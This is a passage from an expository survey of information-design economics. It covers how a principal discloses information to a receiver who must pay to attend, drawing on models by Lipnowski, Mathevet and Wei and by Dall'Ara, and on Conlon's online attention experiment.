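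The restriction to disclosing only x₁ can also be written as a constraint on an average. Let g measure how far a message moves the receiver's belief about x₂ given x₁ from the prior, and require the average of g to be zero. Because g is never negative, no disclosure rule can bring its average below zero, so the constraint has no slack and a Lagrange multiplier is not guaranteed to exist. It is simpler to treat x₁ as the state.

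In another of Doval and Skreta's examples, the judge has his own source of information but only has time to listen to either it or the prosecutor, so she must offer him an investigation at least as useful as his source. Suppose his source would make his verdict right 80 percent of the time. Her original investigation made it right 70 percent of the time, so she has to cut the share of innocent defendants who produce g from 3/7 to 2/7, which lowers her conviction rate from 0.6 to 0.5. Each percentage point of accuracy she has to add lowers her conviction rate by one percentage point. Her best investigation needs only two posteriors.

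### A receiver who pays to process information

A receiver may ignore part of what the principal tells him because taking it in requires effort. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a well-meaning principal, such as a teacher who cares about her student's exam answers but not about the effort they take him. They prove that telling him everything is best in every such problem if and only if there are just two states. With two states there is only one distinction to learn, but with three or more he also chooses which distinctions to learn, and she may withhold one to keep his attention on another.

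Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out how a teacher should inform a student with limited attention when the answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with any number a between −1 and 1 and loses (a − θ)², where θ is the correct answer. His attention cost is κ times the squared distance between his prior and posterior beliefs, averaged over messages. He can choose to learn a less precise version of what the teacher tells him, but he can't learn more than she offers.

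The receiver pays full attention if and only if, for every pair of messages that lead to neighboring answers, the difference between the answers is at least √κ times the distance between the beliefs they lead to. If the teacher explains everything, "true" and "uncertain" lead to answers 1 apart and beliefs √2 apart, so the receiver learns everything only if κ is at most 1/2.

Suppose the three answers are equally likely. For κ between 1/2 and 2, a student who could learn everything does best to ignore whether a question is uncertain. He sorts the questions into two piles, one with all the true ones and one with all the false ones, and splits the uncertain ones evenly between them. He answers 2/3 for the first pile and −2/3 for the second, for an average loss of 2/9, or about 0.222.

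The teacher can do better by telling him less. The table gives her best rule for several values of κ.

| Attention cost κ | What the teacher presents | Loss | Loss if she explains everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21 percent of true and of false questions as uncertain | 0.138 | 0.222 |
| 1.2 | Only whether a question is false | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 1.7 | The same, but with 14 percent of uncertain questions as false | 0.194 | 0.222 |
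| Above 2 | Nothing | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the second rule downplaying and the next two exaggerating. Downplaying works because it makes the student's two-pile shortcut less useful. When κ is 0.8 and some true and false questions are labeled "uncertain", his answers with two piles would be only 0.53 and −0.53 instead of 0.67 and −0.67. He is then only just willing to learn everything the teacher offers. He sometimes answers 0 to a question that is true or false, which is a large but rare mistake. With exaggeration, his mistakes are smaller and more frequent.

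Downplaying improves the student's grade but can leave him worse off once his effort is counted. At κ = 0.8, his gain over learning nothing, net of effort, is 0.27 if the teacher explains everything and 0.17 if she downplays. "Well-meaning" here means only that the teacher wants him to make good decisions.

When κ is 1.2, the teacher drops a distinction altogether, much as she would have to under a rule limiting her to one yes-or-no issue. Such a rule would help a teacher who otherwise explained everything, but not one who already withholds the right things. Lipnowski and colleagues mention similar work by Lester, Persico and Visschers on trials, in which a judge decides what evidence a jury may consider and the jury then chooses which of it to examine. In some of their examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

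### Disclosure that must first win attention

A teacher and a student want the same answers, but when the sender and receiver disagree, the best unrestricted disclosure rule often gives the receiver no reason to listen. For example, a judge gains nothing from the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, so he would skip it if listening took any effort.

*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) adds the receiver's choice of effort to the cutoff problem. The receiver sees the design of the principal's experiment and then chooses his effort, which is the probability that he will see the result. If he doesn't see it, he acts on his prior.

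In the earlier example with a uniform state and a cutoff of 0.75, the principal pools all states above 0.5. The pool's mean is exactly 0.75, so the message is worth nothing to the receiver. Suppose full attention lowers his payoff by 0.02. If she pools the states above 0.6 instead, the mean is 0.8 and the message is worth 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to him, which is just enough to keep his attention. He then acts with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. If attention lowers his payoff by 0.03, she has to pool only the states above 0.7, and he acts with probability 0.3. The larger this loss, the better the information she has to give him to keep his attention, and above 0.031 even full disclosure isn't enough.

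In Dall'Ara's model, the principal doesn't know the receiver's cutoff or attention cost. Receivers with cutoffs near the prior mean benefit most from information because they are least sure what to do. If the state is uniform, full attention costs 0.05 and the principal reveals everything, receivers with cutoffs between 0.32 and 0.68 pay attention. If she instead pools the states above 0.5, the upper limit drops to 0.65. Pooling good news makes some receivers more likely to act, but the attentive receivers who were hardest to convince stop paying attention.

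Dall'Ara proves that if the distribution of cutoffs has a single peak, the principal does best to reveal low states exactly and pool high ones. This kind of rule is also optimal when attention is free, but the principal reveals more when attention has a small cost. If the principal also values attention for its own sake, as a media outlet might, she may split the top pool in two. She gains nothing from offering a menu of experiments tailored to different receivers, because for every menu there is a single experiment that leads each receiver to the same effort and action as the menu does.

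### When two dimensions are harder to learn than one

These models treat a fact about two dimensions much like a fact about one. In the standard model of costly attention, which goes back to Christopher Sims, the cost is proportional to the average reduction in entropy, regardless of what the information is about.

Suppose a product has two independent features, each equally likely to be high or low, and the receiver earns a prize for correctly answering a yes-or-no question. The question might be whether the first feature is high, or whether the two features match. Each answer is "yes" half the time, so the standard model predicts that he will be equally accurate on both questions, even though he has to look at both features to answer the second. If the prize is twice the cost of a unit of information (measured with natural logarithms), the predicted accuracy is e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88.

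Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, propose a broader class of information costs. One family in this class, nested Shannon entropy, groups similar states into nests. The receiver behaves as if he first learned which nest contains the state and then learned about the states within it. They show that, in a two-dimensional task, this family can make a multidimensional state harder to learn about than a one-dimensional one. They say other cost functions in the literature don't make this prediction. If information about whether the features match cost the receiver twice as much as information about either feature, his accuracy on the matching question would fall from 0.88 to 0.73.

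Limited attention matters to a principal whose best message combines dimensions of the state. She could calculate the combination for the receiver, but whether this saves him effort depends on which task requires effort. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, learning about the state takes effort, so a fact about two dimensions is equally hard to learn however she words it. In Bloedel and Segal's model, deciphering her message takes effort, so a simple message is easy to absorb even if it summarizes a great deal.

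### A receiver who attends to one topic at a time

In all of these models, the receiver decides sensibly how much to learn. An online experiment by Conlon (2024), in *Attention, Information, and Persuasion*, suggests that attention also shifts for reasons largely unrelated to the value of information.

Participants made 80 choices between two options, one of which determined their bonus. Option A paid a stated sum, about 40 cents on average, plus a lottery ticket. Option B had six attributes: the numbers of pennies, nickels and dimes, and the colors of three boxes. Each box added 0, 10 or 20 cents, depending on how much the participant had said they liked its color. Five of the six attributes changed at random from one choice to the next. All six were always on the screen, and at the end 74 percent of participants could state the value of every coin and color.

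After 20 choices, Conlon began showing four fifths of participants a message about one attribute of option B, such as a reminder that 12 pennies add 12 cents. He picked the attribute at random and told them so. The message gave them almost no new information, so a Bayesian receiver would have ignored it. But an extra 10 cents in that attribute raised the probability of choosing B by 12.5 percentage points with a message and 7.4 points without one, a 69 percent increase in the effect. Among participants who knew all the values, the increase was 77 percent.

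Participants responded about 10 percent less to the other attributes. Because there were several of these, the total loss offset three quarters of the extra attention, and Conlon couldn't distinguish the net effect on total attention from zero.

In choices 41 to 60, some participants kept seeing the same message, some saw no message, and some saw a message about a different attribute. The table shows how much an extra 10 cents in the first attribute raised the probability of choosing B in these choices.

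| Message in choices 41 to 60 | Effect of 10 cents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None, and none before | 6.4 |
| The same message as before | 12.2 |
| None, after an earlier message | 11.9 |
| A message about a different attribute | 6.7 |

The effect outlasted the message but disappeared as soon as a message about something else replaced it. If participants had learned the value of the first attribute, they would still have known it. A principal who tries to draw attention to two dimensions in turn may therefore end up with attention on only the second.

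This restriction is much weaker than a coordinate limit, because participants still responded to the other attributes about 90 percent as much as before. The stakes were a few cents and nobody was trying to persuade anyone, so the effect may be larger or smaller in advertising or politics.

The messages also made participants 2.2 points more likely to choose option B, even though the attribute they described was no better than average. Conlon infers that people who overlook an attribute treat it as worth nothing, instead of assuming its average value. The receivers in earlier sections never do this. The consumer who saw only that one attribute was worth 0.8 estimated the total at 1.2 or 1.3, but he would estimate 0.8 if he overlooked the hidden attribute. A firm that could draw attention to only one good feature would then sell less than the Bayesian models predict, while a firm whose hidden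 features were bad would sell more.

In the last 20 choices, Conlon tested whether this effect could outweigh bad news. The lottery in option A paid 1 or 2 dollars if five dice added up to 12 or less. Participants estimated their chance of winning at 27 percent on average, but the true chance is about 10 percent. A message that described the lottery without giving the odds made them 9.1 points more likely to choose option A. A message that also told them the chance was 10 percent still made them 5.1 points more likely to choose it, although it was bad news for most of them.
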